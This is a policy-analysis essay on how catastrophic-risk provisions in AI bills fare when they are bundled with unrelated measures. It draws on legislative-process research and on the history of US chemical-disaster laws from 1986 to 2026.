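# How Catastrophic-Risk Provisions Fare When AI Bills Carry Unrelated Policy Goals

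## Why a bill that is moving attracts other goals

A catastrophic-risk provision is a clause in a law meant to prevent or limit rare events that cause mass casualties or very large damage. Laws on chemical plants have contained such clauses for decades, and in the 2020s lawmakers in North America and Europe began to write them for advanced AI. Many of these clauses share a bill with other measures, such as privacy rules, research funding, job training, or children's online safety. Sometimes the clause's sponsors wanted the combination, and sometimes other people added their measures later. Whether these measures help or harm the clause matters to anyone drafting one, and answering that question starts with why bills attract additional measures.

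### What counts as a catastrophic-risk provision

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the US House of Representatives released in June 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk (Roll Call, 2026) of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the risk must also come from one of three causes: a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack by a model, or harmful action that a model takes without meaningful human oversight.

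State laws in California, New York and Illinois use much the same definition but add that the harm must arise from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Ten separate accidents that each killed six people would fall outside the state definition, while the House wording could be read to count them together. Under either wording, a ban on cloned voices in telephone fraud is not a catastrophic-risk provision. Chemical and climate laws do not use this threshold, so their clauses have to be classified by aim.

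All four texts that the Future of Privacy Forum compared require large developers to publish a safety framework. This document explains how the developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects the model from theft and decides on release. All four texts also require developers to report incidents to a government office. For most incidents, the deadline is 15 days in the House draft and California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

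Some bills add outside audits so that developers' frameworks do not go unchecked. The House draft would have a licensed auditor examine each large developer every six months to assess whether it follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, since employees would be the first to know if a framework were inadequate. A worker whose employer retaliates could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors.

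The power to block a model's release is the strongest kind of provision, because the others mostly produce information or protect the people who have it. Trahan's summary lists no such power for any agency. The closest provision lets federal and state attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. A bill can therefore keep most of its safety headings but lose the one clause that could stop a dangerous model from being released.

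### Vehicles and what they carry

People who work in legislatures use the word "vehicle" for a bill they expect to advance. In 2025, House Republicans used the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package, as a vehicle for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. The moratorium was an example of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. If it had passed, states could not have enforced many of their existing AI rules.

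A rider is a provision attached to a bill on a different subject. When Congress tightened the rules for credit-card companies in 2009, Senator Tom Coburn attached a clause that let visitors carry loaded guns in national parks, and it became law with the rest of the bill. An omnibus bill joins measures from several policy areas for a single vote. The omnibus bill Congress passed in December 2020 combined a year's government spending, pandemic relief, a ban on surprise medical bills and a small-claims tribunal for copyright disputes.

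Some bills are must-pass, meaning lawmakers feel bound to enact them on schedule. The usual American example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. That record makes it one of the most attractive bills in Washington for lawmakers who want to attach other provisions.

### Scarce windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how proposals wait, and what they wait for, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in the US federal government. He started from an idea in organisation theory. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen had argued in 1972 that organisations do not move in order from problem to solution to decision. They described a "garbage can" in which all of these mix together, including "solutions looking for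 issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*).

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams, which Cairney and Jones (2016) describe in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, and only a tiny fraction of problems get any. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and recombine proposals, often for years, until influential people have grown used to them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and interest-group pressure, which together give lawmakers a motive and an opportunity to act. The streams run largely independently, and major change becomes likely when they meet, in a short interval that Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Kingdon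 wrote in a sentence quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

A moving bill attracts other goals because proposals take years to develop, while public attention can fade in weeks. According to the Maricopa textbook, for example, public interest in gun laws generally fades within a month of a mass shooting. At any moment, then, there are many more finished proposals than opportunities to pass them. An advocate with a finished proposal can wait for an opportunity of her own or add the proposal to a bill that is already moving. That bill has sponsors, a place in the timetable and a public justification, so adding a clause to it is easier than starting again.

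A provision does not have to fit closely with the problem a bill addresses. Most problems can be described in several ways, so a bill about competition with China can plausibly include a clause on chip factories, school science or AI safety. Kingdon called the people who match solutions to problems "policy entrepreneurs". They keep a solution ready and look for a problem to attach it to, and he compared them to surfers waiting for the big wave.

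Nicole Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé summarises, split Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is joined to a proposal to produce a bill. The bill then passes or fails in a separate decision window, where party numbers and veto powers count for more than the merits of the idea. A bill's manager who is a few votes short at that stage has good reason to accept a clause on nearly any subject from members who can supply those votes, and may also look for clauses to offer them.

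Advocates of catastrophic-risk provisions have particular reason to attach them to bills that are moving for other reasons. Rising crime or foreclosure figures alarm people, but there are no such figures for a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Even an accident does not always open a policy window. Thomas Birkland found that its effect depends on how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Public concern may not fill the gap. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media led the attention of US policymakers when the public was discussing AI's economic side, but not when it was discussing AI's ethics. Ethics is a wider category than catastrophic risk, so the result is suggestive at best, but it points to bills on jobs and industry as the more likely vehicles.

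The argument above is an inference from Kingdon, whose framework is easier to apply than to test. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that a leading scholar of the approach had picked out as good examples. They found that few engaged seriously with wider policy theory, and that some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. Kingdon's framework explains why people would want to attach a proposal to a moving bill, but judging whether they are wise to do so requires counting what happened to the bills.

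### Bursts of attention and rival committees

Kingdon also leaves it rather unclear why most policies go unchanged for decades. In the 1990s, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed this question with punctuated-equilibrium theory, which holds that policy is stable for long periods broken by short bursts of large change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) attribute this pattern to limited attention. A government can handle thousands of subjects at once only by leaving each to its own small community of officials, committee members and lobbyists. Congress as a whole and the president can take up only a few at a time, which is why policy windows are scarce.

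Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for cases where one interest dominates such a community. A monopoly depends on a simple, favourable public image of the subject, and it dampens pressure for change as long as that image holds. American nuclear power had a policy monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise, and lost it when opponents linked it to danger and pollution. Once an issue has been redefined in this way, people who had stayed out feel entitled to a say, and small events can set off large changes.

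Federal crime policy in the late 1960s shows how a burst of attention can carry several causes through Congress at once. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, though Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three drove the others. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Besides grants to local police, the act contained new rules on wiretapping and handgun sales.

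Some of the newcomers are other committees. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed a series of issues through committee hearings and found that other committees often claim a subject once people start to describe it differently. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* examines how they do this, covering every committee hearing on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986. Strict rules govern which committee may handle a bill, but chairs have more freedom to hold hearings that don't involve one. They can use these hearings to establish an interest in a new subject or to push a slower rival into acting.

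Committees care about jurisdiction because they regard it as their property ("turf", as King (1994) calls it) and because it has a large effect on what policies emerge, if any do. AI is unusually easy to redefine as a matter of commerce, copyright, defence, schooling, electricity supply or child protection, and each description gives a different committee a reason to want its own title in the bill. An AI bill can therefore grow without anyone trading votes.

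### Rules that let unrelated matter in or keep it out

How far the attraction gets depends on procedure, and legislatures differ a good deal.

In the US House of Representatives, an amendment must be germane, meaning it must concern the subject already under consideration. The rule is strict as written, but a majority can waive it through the special rule that the Rules Committee writes for most major bills. In practice, the majority party's leaders decide which unrelated matter comes in. Broad bills are also easier to add to without a waiver. A bill confined to one narrow subject can exclude most amendments, but one that already covers several subjects of a kind is open to another of the same kind.

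The Senate requires amendments to be germane only on spending bills, budget measures and bills on which it has already voted to limit debate. On other bills, senators may offer unrelated amendments, as Coburn did when he proposed a gun amendment to a credit-card bill. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a proposal with 55 supporters may be unable to pass on its own but have an excellent chance as part of a defence bill. The larger bill's sponsors also need 60 votes, and can seldom get them all from one party.

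Reconciliation bills, a special class of budget bill, can pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. This makes them attractive vehicles for unrelated provisions, so in the 1980s the Senate adopted the Byrd rule to keep such provisions out. Any senator may object to a provision that changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy aim, and overcoming a valid objection takes 60 votes. A requirement that AI companies publish a safety plan costs the Treasury almost nothing, so it is close to a textbook case of what the rule excludes, unless its drafters find a way to tie it to federal spending or revenue.

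Most American state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, but the federal constitution does not. The rule's scope varies among the states where AI laws have come from. California's covers all statutes, Illinois's exempts spending bills, and New York's applies only to private and local bills. Courts tend to interpret "subject" broadly, so a single-subject rule is more likely to stop a gun clause in a banking bill than a chatbot clause in an AI bill.

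At Westminster, an amendment must fall within the scope of the bill, meaning its purposes as introduced. In the Commons the chair rules on this, and in the Lords the members decide, with advice from the clerks. Ministers introduce most bills that become law, so they can draft narrowly to keep a subject out. This is harder with a bill that is broad by nature, and members whose cause has no bill of its own watch for such bills.

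### Three measures of how a provision fares

Enactment is the simplest of the three. A provision counts as enacted if it became law in its own bill or in another, because a bill can die while its text survives in a different one. Counting only bill numbers would record that as a failure.

The "content kept" measure compares the enacted text with the text the sponsors first introduced. The comparison has to include who is covered, what they must do, who enforces it and what the penalty is for a breach, as well as the headings. An audit requirement can keep its heading but lose much of its use if the company may choose any auditor and faces no penalty for a bad report.

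After a provision is enacted, legislators can repeal it, delay it, leave it unfunded or let it expire under a sunset clause, and Congress can override a state's provision through preemption. Some provisions may be more durable than others because, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, the new institutions that a burst of attention creates tend to remain after the public loses interest. By that reasoning, a clause that sets up a staffed office should outlast one that only imposes a duty. The AI laws are too recent to show whether this is true, since California, New York and Illinois adopted theirs only in 2025 and 2026. American rules on chemical disasters offer a longer record, dating back to 1986.

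## What research on bundled bills shows about their chances

Members of the US Congress introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term, and only about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. A catastrophic-risk provision introduced as a standalone bill therefore starts with poor odds. Bills that leaders fold into larger packages do far better, but leaders choose which bills to fold in, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the packaging.

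### How often bundled bills become law

Krutz (2001) made the first large count in *Hitching a Ride*. He used Congressional Quarterly's yearly almanacs to identify 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders attached 511 of these bills, or 16%, to omnibus bills. Of those 511, 98% became law, compared with 28% of the rest. Congress also enacted more than 98% of the 242 omnibus bills that Krutz identified from the period 1949 to 1994.

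Casas, Denny and Wilkerson later compared the texts of bills by computer in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020). They looked for hitchhiker bills, which fail to pass alone but whose text becomes law inside another bill. Across two decades, about half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. The count is conservative because it leaves out bills that became law only in part or as part of another bill in a later Congress.

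Counting hitchhikers also doubles the number of members who can claim at least one enacted bill, and the additional sponsors are more often members of the minority party and people without leadership posts. A sponsor can even get a provision enacted while opposing the bill that contains it, as the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, shows. The bill that became the act began as seven pages on mortgage help for military personnel, and the final law ran to about 900. It included a nursing-home transparency measure that LegBranch traces to a Republican's bill, although no Republican voted for the act.

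Bundling has grown since then. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracked about 550 Senate bills per Congress that got past the committee stage. Between the 2017–19 and 2021–23 Congresses, the number that became law inside larger packages rose from 36 to 102, or from 7% to 18%. The share that died in the Senate fell from 49% to 37%. Of the more than 700 House bills that reached the Senate in each Congress, the share that became law inside other bills rose from 7% to 12%, while the share that became law alone stayed at 28%. This suggests that the additional bundled House bills would otherwise have died, though the study did not test this.

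In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a broader count covering 30 years and both chambers, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. The practice has become so common that the Center for Effective Lawmaking, the research group that Volden and Wiseman direct, credits members of Congress for both kinds of bill when rating them. The scores it released in March 2025, for the Congress of 2023–25, use this method (Center for Effective Lawmaking, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025).

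E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that many legislative vehicles come from deadlines Congress sets for itself. Lawmakers write expiry dates into many programmes and fund most agencies a year at a time, so the same laws keep coming up for renewal. Letting them lapse would hurt constituents of both parties, which gives members a reason to agree, and committees plan much of their work around these dates. An expiring programme gives the sponsor of a risk provision a more predictable opportunity than one of Kingdon's policy windows, because the expiry date is known years ahead.

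### Which bills leaders let in

Since nearly every package passes, Krutz argued that the real decision comes earlier, when leaders choose which bills to include. He used logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each feature of a bill changed its chance of being included.

Opposition increased a bill's chance of being attached to a package. If that chance was otherwise even, opposition within Congress added 30 percentage points and opposition from the president added 39. For a bill with the average chance of 16%, Krutz's coefficient for opposition in Congress implies an increase to about 43%. Leaders use packages to move bills that would struggle alone. In 1982, for instance, Senate leaders attached an airport programme to a popular tax bill because the programme's direction was in dispute and it had to go through nine committees.

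The Senate used the same tactic on a larger scale for public-lands bills. Tom Coburn, the senator who later attached the gun clause to the credit-card bill, used procedural objections to block 90 separate bills, partly over their combined cost. The committee's chairman, Jeff Bingaman, then bundled all 90 into one measure, as the Wilson Center's *Omnibus Public Lands Bill Completes Long, Winding Journey* recounts. Such objections are much harder to sustain against a package that matters to dozens of members than against one small bill.

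Krutz's results are mixed for AI provisions. Bills on subjects that many committees share, as AI is, were much more likely to be attached to larger bills. But prominence had the largest effect in his model, and it made attachment less likely. Being one standard deviation more prominent than average cut a bill's chance from 50% to about 6%. Krutz explains that members and presidents want a real say on major measures and would resent leaders who buried them in a larger bill. A little-noticed reporting duty might therefore be easier to attach to a defence bill than a prominent AI safety bill would be.

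The size of the prominence effect is uncertain. Krutz measured prominence by the length of a bill's write-up in the almanac, and a bill may have had a shorter write-up because leaders absorbed it early. His technology sample is also small, with 14 of the 511 attachments concerning space, science or technology, compared with 66 on health and 54 on defence.

Few members read everything in a package, which helps small clauses survive. Asked what was in the spending package of October 1998, Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity" (quoted by Krutz). This can also hurt a risk provision, since members may also miss a late edit to its penalty or definition.

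### Trading votes

A logroll is a trade in which groups of lawmakers support each other's measures. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic defence of it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). An ordinary vote counts the same whether a member cares a great deal about a bill or barely at all. Trading lets members give up a vote on something minor to win one on something important, so both sides can end up better off. Buchanan and Tullock also saw that under majority rule, the traders can pass the cost of their projects on to everyone outside the deal, so the legislature may approve projects that cost more than they are worth.

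William Riker and Steven Brams showed in "The Paradox of Vote Trading" (1973) that a series of sensible trades can leave every member worse off. In a simplified version with three members, each pair makes one trade, in which both partners gain 1 and the third member loses 3. After all three trades, each member has gained 2 as a partner and lost 3 as the outsider, a net loss of 1. All three would be better off if trading were banned, but a member who refuses to trade while the other two make their deal loses 3 instead of 1.

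Logrolling favours measures with concentrated benefits, such as a military contract for one district, because their supporters care enough to trade votes for them. Krutz's data fit this pattern. For a bill with an otherwise even chance of being attached to a larger bill, having concentrated benefits raised that chance by 23 percentage points. The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is spread over everyone and may never become visible. Few members are likely to make it their top priority, so the risk provision is an obvious candidate to drop when a coalition has to give something up. This conclusion is an inference from the theory, and Krutz did not test it.

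### Additions that sink a bill

Some additions to a bill lose more votes than they gain. A killer amendment loses so many that the bill no longer has a majority, and some of its backers may want that outcome.

The standard example dates from 1956, when the House was considering a bill to provide federal money for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment 225 to 192, then rejected the amended bill 224 to 194. Northern Democrats generally wanted both the money and the condition. Many southern Democrats would accept the money only without the condition, and many Republicans opposed federal school aid altogether. Dozens of Republicans voted for the amendment and then against the bill.

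Northern Democrats could have saved the bill by voting against the Powell amendment, but they would have had to explain to their constituents why they had voted to fund segregated schools. Whether the original bill had a majority is still open to dispute, because the House never voted on it without the amendment. The evidence for a majority comes from members' statements and their other votes.

Clear cases of an amendment sinking a bill are hard to find. In "'Killer' Amendments in Congress" (1999), John Wilkerson examined amendments that people at the time had described as killers and found very little evidence that they had sunk bills. Jeffery Jenkins and Michael Munger searched voting records more systematically in "Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress" (2003) and concluded that successful killer amendments exist but are very rare.

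One likely reason is that a bill's supporters can usually recognize an amendment meant to defeat it. If they have a majority, they can vote the amendment down, or accept it and remove it at a later stage. The tactic works best when voting against the amendment would be embarrassing, as it was in 1956. An amendment on children's safety could put members in a similar position.

Harmful additions may be more common than they appear in voting records, because roll calls capture only amendments that reached a vote. If a committee chair adds a title that drives away 15 supporters, leaders may never schedule the bill, leaving no vote for researchers to study.

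### A vote count

Adding provisions can help a bill up to a point and then defeat it. In an invented example, a bill needs 60 votes in a chamber of 100 members, and a version confined to catastrophic AI risk has 52 supporters. Its sponsors add rules on children's safety online, then rights over digital copies of a person's face or voice, then preemption of state AI laws.

| Bill | Votes gained | Votes lost | Total | Result |
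|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Catastrophic risk alone | – | – | 52 | Fails |
| With children's safety | 12 | 5 | 59 | Fails |
| With likeness rights as well | 4 | 2 | 61 | Passes |
| With preemption as well | 6 | 15 | 52 | Fails |

Adding children's safety gains the bill a net seven votes, leaving it one short of passing. Adding likeness rights gains only two more, but that is enough to pass the bill, so supporters of likeness rights could ask for a great deal in return, including changes to the risk provision. Adding preemption then attracts six new members but drives away 15, which returns the bill to its original vote count.

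A bill's chances depend as much on the voting rule as on what is added to it. If 51 votes were enough, the risk bill would pass by itself, and its sponsors would not need to bargain. The version with preemption would also pass, although the same addition can defeat the bill when more votes are required.

Real sponsors do not have such a table. They learn how much support an addition would lose mostly by asking members, who may exaggerate their objections to get something in return. The gains and losses also depend on each other, since a member who dislikes preemption might accept it in exchange for strong rules on children's safety.

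### Weighing passage against strength

The winning version in the table has 61 votes, but the vote count doesn't measure how much of the risk provision remained after bargaining. One way to account for both is to multiply the chance of passage by the share of the provision that remains, which gives its expected strength.

In another invented example, a narrow bill that keeps the whole measure has a 10% chance of passing, while a package that keeps 40% of it has a 30% chance.

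Narrow bill: 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.10

Package: 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12

The package scores slightly higher than the narrow bill, but small changes reverse the order. The package's score would fall to 0.09 if it kept only 30% of the measure, or to 0.08 if it kept 40% but had a 20% chance of passing. A narrow bill with a 15% chance of passing would score 0.15, well above the package's score. With the other numbers unchanged, the package must keep at least a third of the measure, or have at least a 25% chance of passing, to match the narrow bill.

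The result also depends on how many times sponsors can try. If they can try again in each Congress with the same odds, the narrow bill has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and the package has a 66% chance. But the package keeps only 40% of the measure, so its expected strength is 0.26, compared with 0.27 for the narrow bill. After two attempts, the package is still ahead, by 0.20 to 0.19. The advantage of waiting disappears if a catastrophe is likely in the meantime, or if sponsors can strengthen a weak law once it is in force.

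The share of a measure that survives is the hardest number to estimate, because losing one clause can matter more than keeping several others. Counts of hitchhiker bills offer little help, since they could miss a measure that leaders cut to 40% of its original size.

### Public support is a different test

Supporters of broad packages often argue that bundling makes a bill more popular. The best-known evidence comes from climate policy. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, ran survey experiments in which Americans judged hypothetical climate plans with and without economic and social measures. A job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers and unionised clean-energy jobs each raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points. Most of the overall gain came from Democrats, and Republican support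 did not fall.

State decarbonisation bills, by contrast, seem to fare worse when they carry social-justice goals. Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess examined 418 such bills that passed between 2015 and 2020 and 450 that failed, according to a summary in UC Santa Barbara's *Common Ground*. About a third of the enacted bills had sponsors from both parties. Republicans tended to support bills that offered financial incentives or widened choice for consumers and businesses, and to oppose bills that used academic language about social justice. In an earlier version of the research, *Advancing Bipartisan Decarbonization Policies* (2021), which covered 356 enacted and 372 failed bills, Marshall found that bills without explicit environmental-justice components were disproportionately likely to pass.

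These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different additions. Bergquist and colleagues mostly tested additions on jobs and economic security, while the state bills that struggled had explicit environmental justice provisions. Republican legislators did support climate policies designed to help poor people, and the bipartisan bills tended to frame such help in economic terms.

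A later experiment makes the optimistic result look less secure. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies alone, and four other groups rated the same policies with an addition. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), adding social-justice measures lowered average support by 0.05, and adding a pause on new environmental regulations lowered it by 0.08. Adding infrastructure or economic redistribution made no significant difference.

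The pause on regulation was meant to attract conservatives, but their support barely moved. Liberal support fell from 0.71 to 0.59, which narrowed the gap between the two sides. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the parts of a bill they dislike than to the parts they like. If legislators react in the same way, sponsors will tend to expect a concession to gain more votes and lose fewer than it actually does.

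The two experiments do not directly contradict each other. The redistribution group in the later experiment saw measures such as a tax increase on high earners, a public health-insurance option and monthly cash payments. Unionised jobs were only one of four measures, so the group's average could hide a gain from them.

A reliable gain in public support may still win no votes in a legislature. If a jobs programme makes a climate bill more popular among Democrats, much of the gain may fall in districts whose members already planned to vote for it. Passage depends more on the opinions of the few members whose votes could go either way, and of the committee chairs and leaders who can stop a bill before any vote. Survey respondents also read a short, neutral description. Marshall and colleagues deliberately removed party labels, which opponents of a real bill would supply at once. Broad support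 might still help over a longer period by changing who wins elections, but neither experiment followed people long enough to test this.

### Why likely winners attract riders

Krutz's 98% and 28% are not a fair measure of how much attachment helps a bill, because the two groups differed before attachment. If attachment did explain the whole gap, it would more than triple a bill's chances, and by the expected-strength formula a package would be worth joining even if it kept only 29% of the measure.

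Advocates attach provisions to bills that are already likely to pass, as Kingdon's account implies, and the annual defence bill would almost certainly pass with fewer riders. Leaders also keep out additions that might endanger the package, and Krutz described them as nearly perfect strategists in building these bills. A success rate of 98% may therefore reflect leaders' judgement more than the effect of bundling.

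Selection can also make bundling look worse than it is. Sponsors who have the votes don't need to add provisions to win more, so additions may be more common in bills that were already short of votes. In the state climate data, legislators may have put environmental-justice language mainly into ambitious bills that faced strong opposition anyway, and those bills might have failed without it. Krutz's finding that leaders tend to include opposed bills in packages suggests that they don't only choose bills that would pass easily, but his model could adjust only for features he could measure.

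Legislatures won't let researchers attach riders to bills at random. Comparing successive versions of one bill partly makes up for this, because the sponsors and the core measure stay the same as provisions are added. But records are often missing for the final stage, when bargaining is most intense. Gelman's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* examines seven landmark laws. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking, about 15% of the ideas in those laws entered at the very end of the process, when nobody can trace who proposed them.

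## Chemical disaster rules carried by larger US laws, 1986 to 2026

Another way to study how a larger bill affects a provision is to compare provisions that address the same danger in different bills. Congress has legislated three times against the mass release of toxic chemicals from industrial plants. It put the first measure in a 1986 law on cleaning up waste sites, the second in a 1990 law on air pollution and the third in a 2006 spending bill. The three measures fared very differently after they passed, and the record is long enough to ask why. Because all three became law, they can't show whether a larger bill improves a provision's odds of passing.

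### Right-to-know rules in the Superfund law

In December 1984, a methyl isocyanate gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, a leak of another chemical at the Institute plant sent more than 100 people to the hospital. In most states, people who lived near such plants had no legal right to find out what the plants released.

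Bhopal had created an opportunity to legislate on chemical disasters, and Congress needed to renew Superfund, the federal programme that cleans up abandoned toxic-waste sites. Most of Superfund's money came from taxes that expired in September 1985. The renewal bill mainly concerned waste that companies had already dumped, but a title on chemicals still in use was close enough to that subject to include.

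The House bill already required companies to inform the public about the location and release of about 400 extremely toxic chemicals. Two Democrats, Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski, proposed an amendment to widen this section. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*, it required businesses of all types to report routine emissions that posed long-term as well as short-term health risks. The House adopted the amendment on 10 December 1985 by 212 votes to 211.

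The original section covered chemicals that could cause another Bhopal. Much of what the amendment added concerned slower harm, such as cancer from years of low-level exposure. Supporters still used the disaster to argue for the amendment, which nearly failed. *Superfund*, the League of Conservation Voters' note on the vote, starts with Bhopal and the public outcry that followed, then moves on to everyday emissions in Americans' "back yards".

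The right-to-know rules don't seem to have endangered the Superfund bill, which was held up mainly by a dispute over whether to tax petrochemical companies or manufacturers in general. *The 1985/1986 Amendments to the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (1986), an outline for a law-school conference, described negotiators as still stalled over financing that April. Congress finished the bill only days before it adjourned, and President Reagan signed it on 17 October 1986. He let a renewal of the Clean Water Act, which Congress had finished just as late, lapse without his signature. If the right-to-know rules had been in that bill, they would have lapsed too, for reasons unrelated to their merits.

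The *Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986* included the chemical rules as Title III, alongside provisions on leaking underground tanks, pollution insurance, clean-up at military sites and the purchase of property at Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State. Title III required each state to set up an emergency commission, which appointed local planning committees. A plant that held more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance had to notify the commission and help the local committee prepare an emergency plan. If the substance escaped, the plant had to alert both bodies immediately. Plants also had to give local fire departments an inventory of their hazardous chemicals. The Edgar–Sikorski addition led to yearly emissions reports, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes.

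Title III did not require plants to become safer. A company could store any amount of methyl isocyanate if it reported the quantity and took part in emergency planning. But Title III had no expiry date, and companies, states and local volunteers did most of the work, so it depended little on annual decisions in Washington. Its main duties are still in force in 2026.

### Accident prevention in the Clean Air Act

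The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 dealt mostly with acid rain, smog and routine toxic emissions, but they also created a duty to prevent chemical accidents. The general duty clause in Section 112(r), a small part of the act, requires companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to identify what could go wrong, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the harm if a release happens. EPA can enforce the clause even where it has not written a detailed rule.

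Plants with more than a threshold amount of a listed substance must also submit a risk-management plan. The plan describes the plant's accident history, prevention programme and emergency arrangements. It also includes a worst-case scenario, which estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion would reach if the plant lost the contents of its largest vessel, and how many people live within that distance.

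Section 112(r) also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or Chemical Safety Board. Congress modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes, because members thought existing agencies were not investigating chemical disasters properly. The board cannot fine anyone. Jordan Barab, a former official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), said in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* that EPA and OSHA mainly determine whether a company broke a rule, while the board can look for causes that no rule covers, such as worker fatigue or poor maintenance.

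Both the board and the plans took most of a decade. Congress authorised the board in one law but left its funding to a separate spending bill. For several years the White House preferred to have EPA and OSHA investigate accidents, and the board did not open until January 1998. EPA issued its rule on risk-management plans in 1996 and gave plants until June 1999 to submit them.

Some of the information in the plans was public for only a short time, if at all. EPA had intended to put the worst-case scenarios online, but security officials and chemical companies warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. In August 1999, less than seven weeks after the plans were due, President Clinton signed a law restricting access. Under the rules that followed, people can read the scenarios in federal reading rooms, but only for a limited number of plants each month. The restrictions were themselves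 added to a bill that had begun as an exemption for propane sellers. In the House debate that July (Congressional Record, 1999), Gene Green of Texas described a rival bill that every Democrat on his subcommittee had supported. He believed it would have protected plants from terrorists while respecting right-to-know laws.

The rest of the prevention programme has changed with the presidency, because section 112(r) leaves the details to EPA. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. EPA published a stricter rule on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office. In December 2019, under President Trump, EPA repealed several of the rule's major provisions. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued another strict rule that required some plants to study safer technologies. EPA's *Accidental Release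 Prevention Requirements* (2026), published that February, proposed to cut back the 2024 rule.

EPA estimates that the proposal would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. The Chemical Safety Board called it "a significant step backwards" in preventing catastrophic accidents. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later that year. The 2024 version stands until a final rule takes effect.

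Biden's EPA had goals for the 2024 rule besides chemical safety. According to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, the rule stems from an order in which Biden told agencies to address climate change and environmental justice. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and EPA cites the revocation as a reason to change the rule. The additional goals may have made the rule easier to attack. But EPA had also cut back the 2017 rule, which came from an order about chemical safety alone, so it might have moved to cut back the 2024 rule even without the additional goals.

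Congress has been more protective of the board, which costs about $14 million a year and has fewer than 50 employees. Trump's budgets proposed closing it five times from 2017 onwards, on the grounds that it duplicated EPA and OSHA, and Congress refused every time. In January 2026 Congress approved $14 million for the board in a package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Those votes don't measure support for the board itself, since few members would oppose a large spending package over one small agency.

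The board must get through the same process again for fiscal 2027, for which Trump has requested $0. In June 2026, a House committee chose to keep the board's funding level (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*, 2026). A few days earlier, a chemical tank had failed in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Ludwig discussed the disaster alongside the plan to close the board (*Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, 2026). By the end of November, Congress had still not finished the full-year spending bills. Federal agencies were relying on a stopgap law that runs out on 11 December, and Trapnell considered another stopgap the most likely outcome (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

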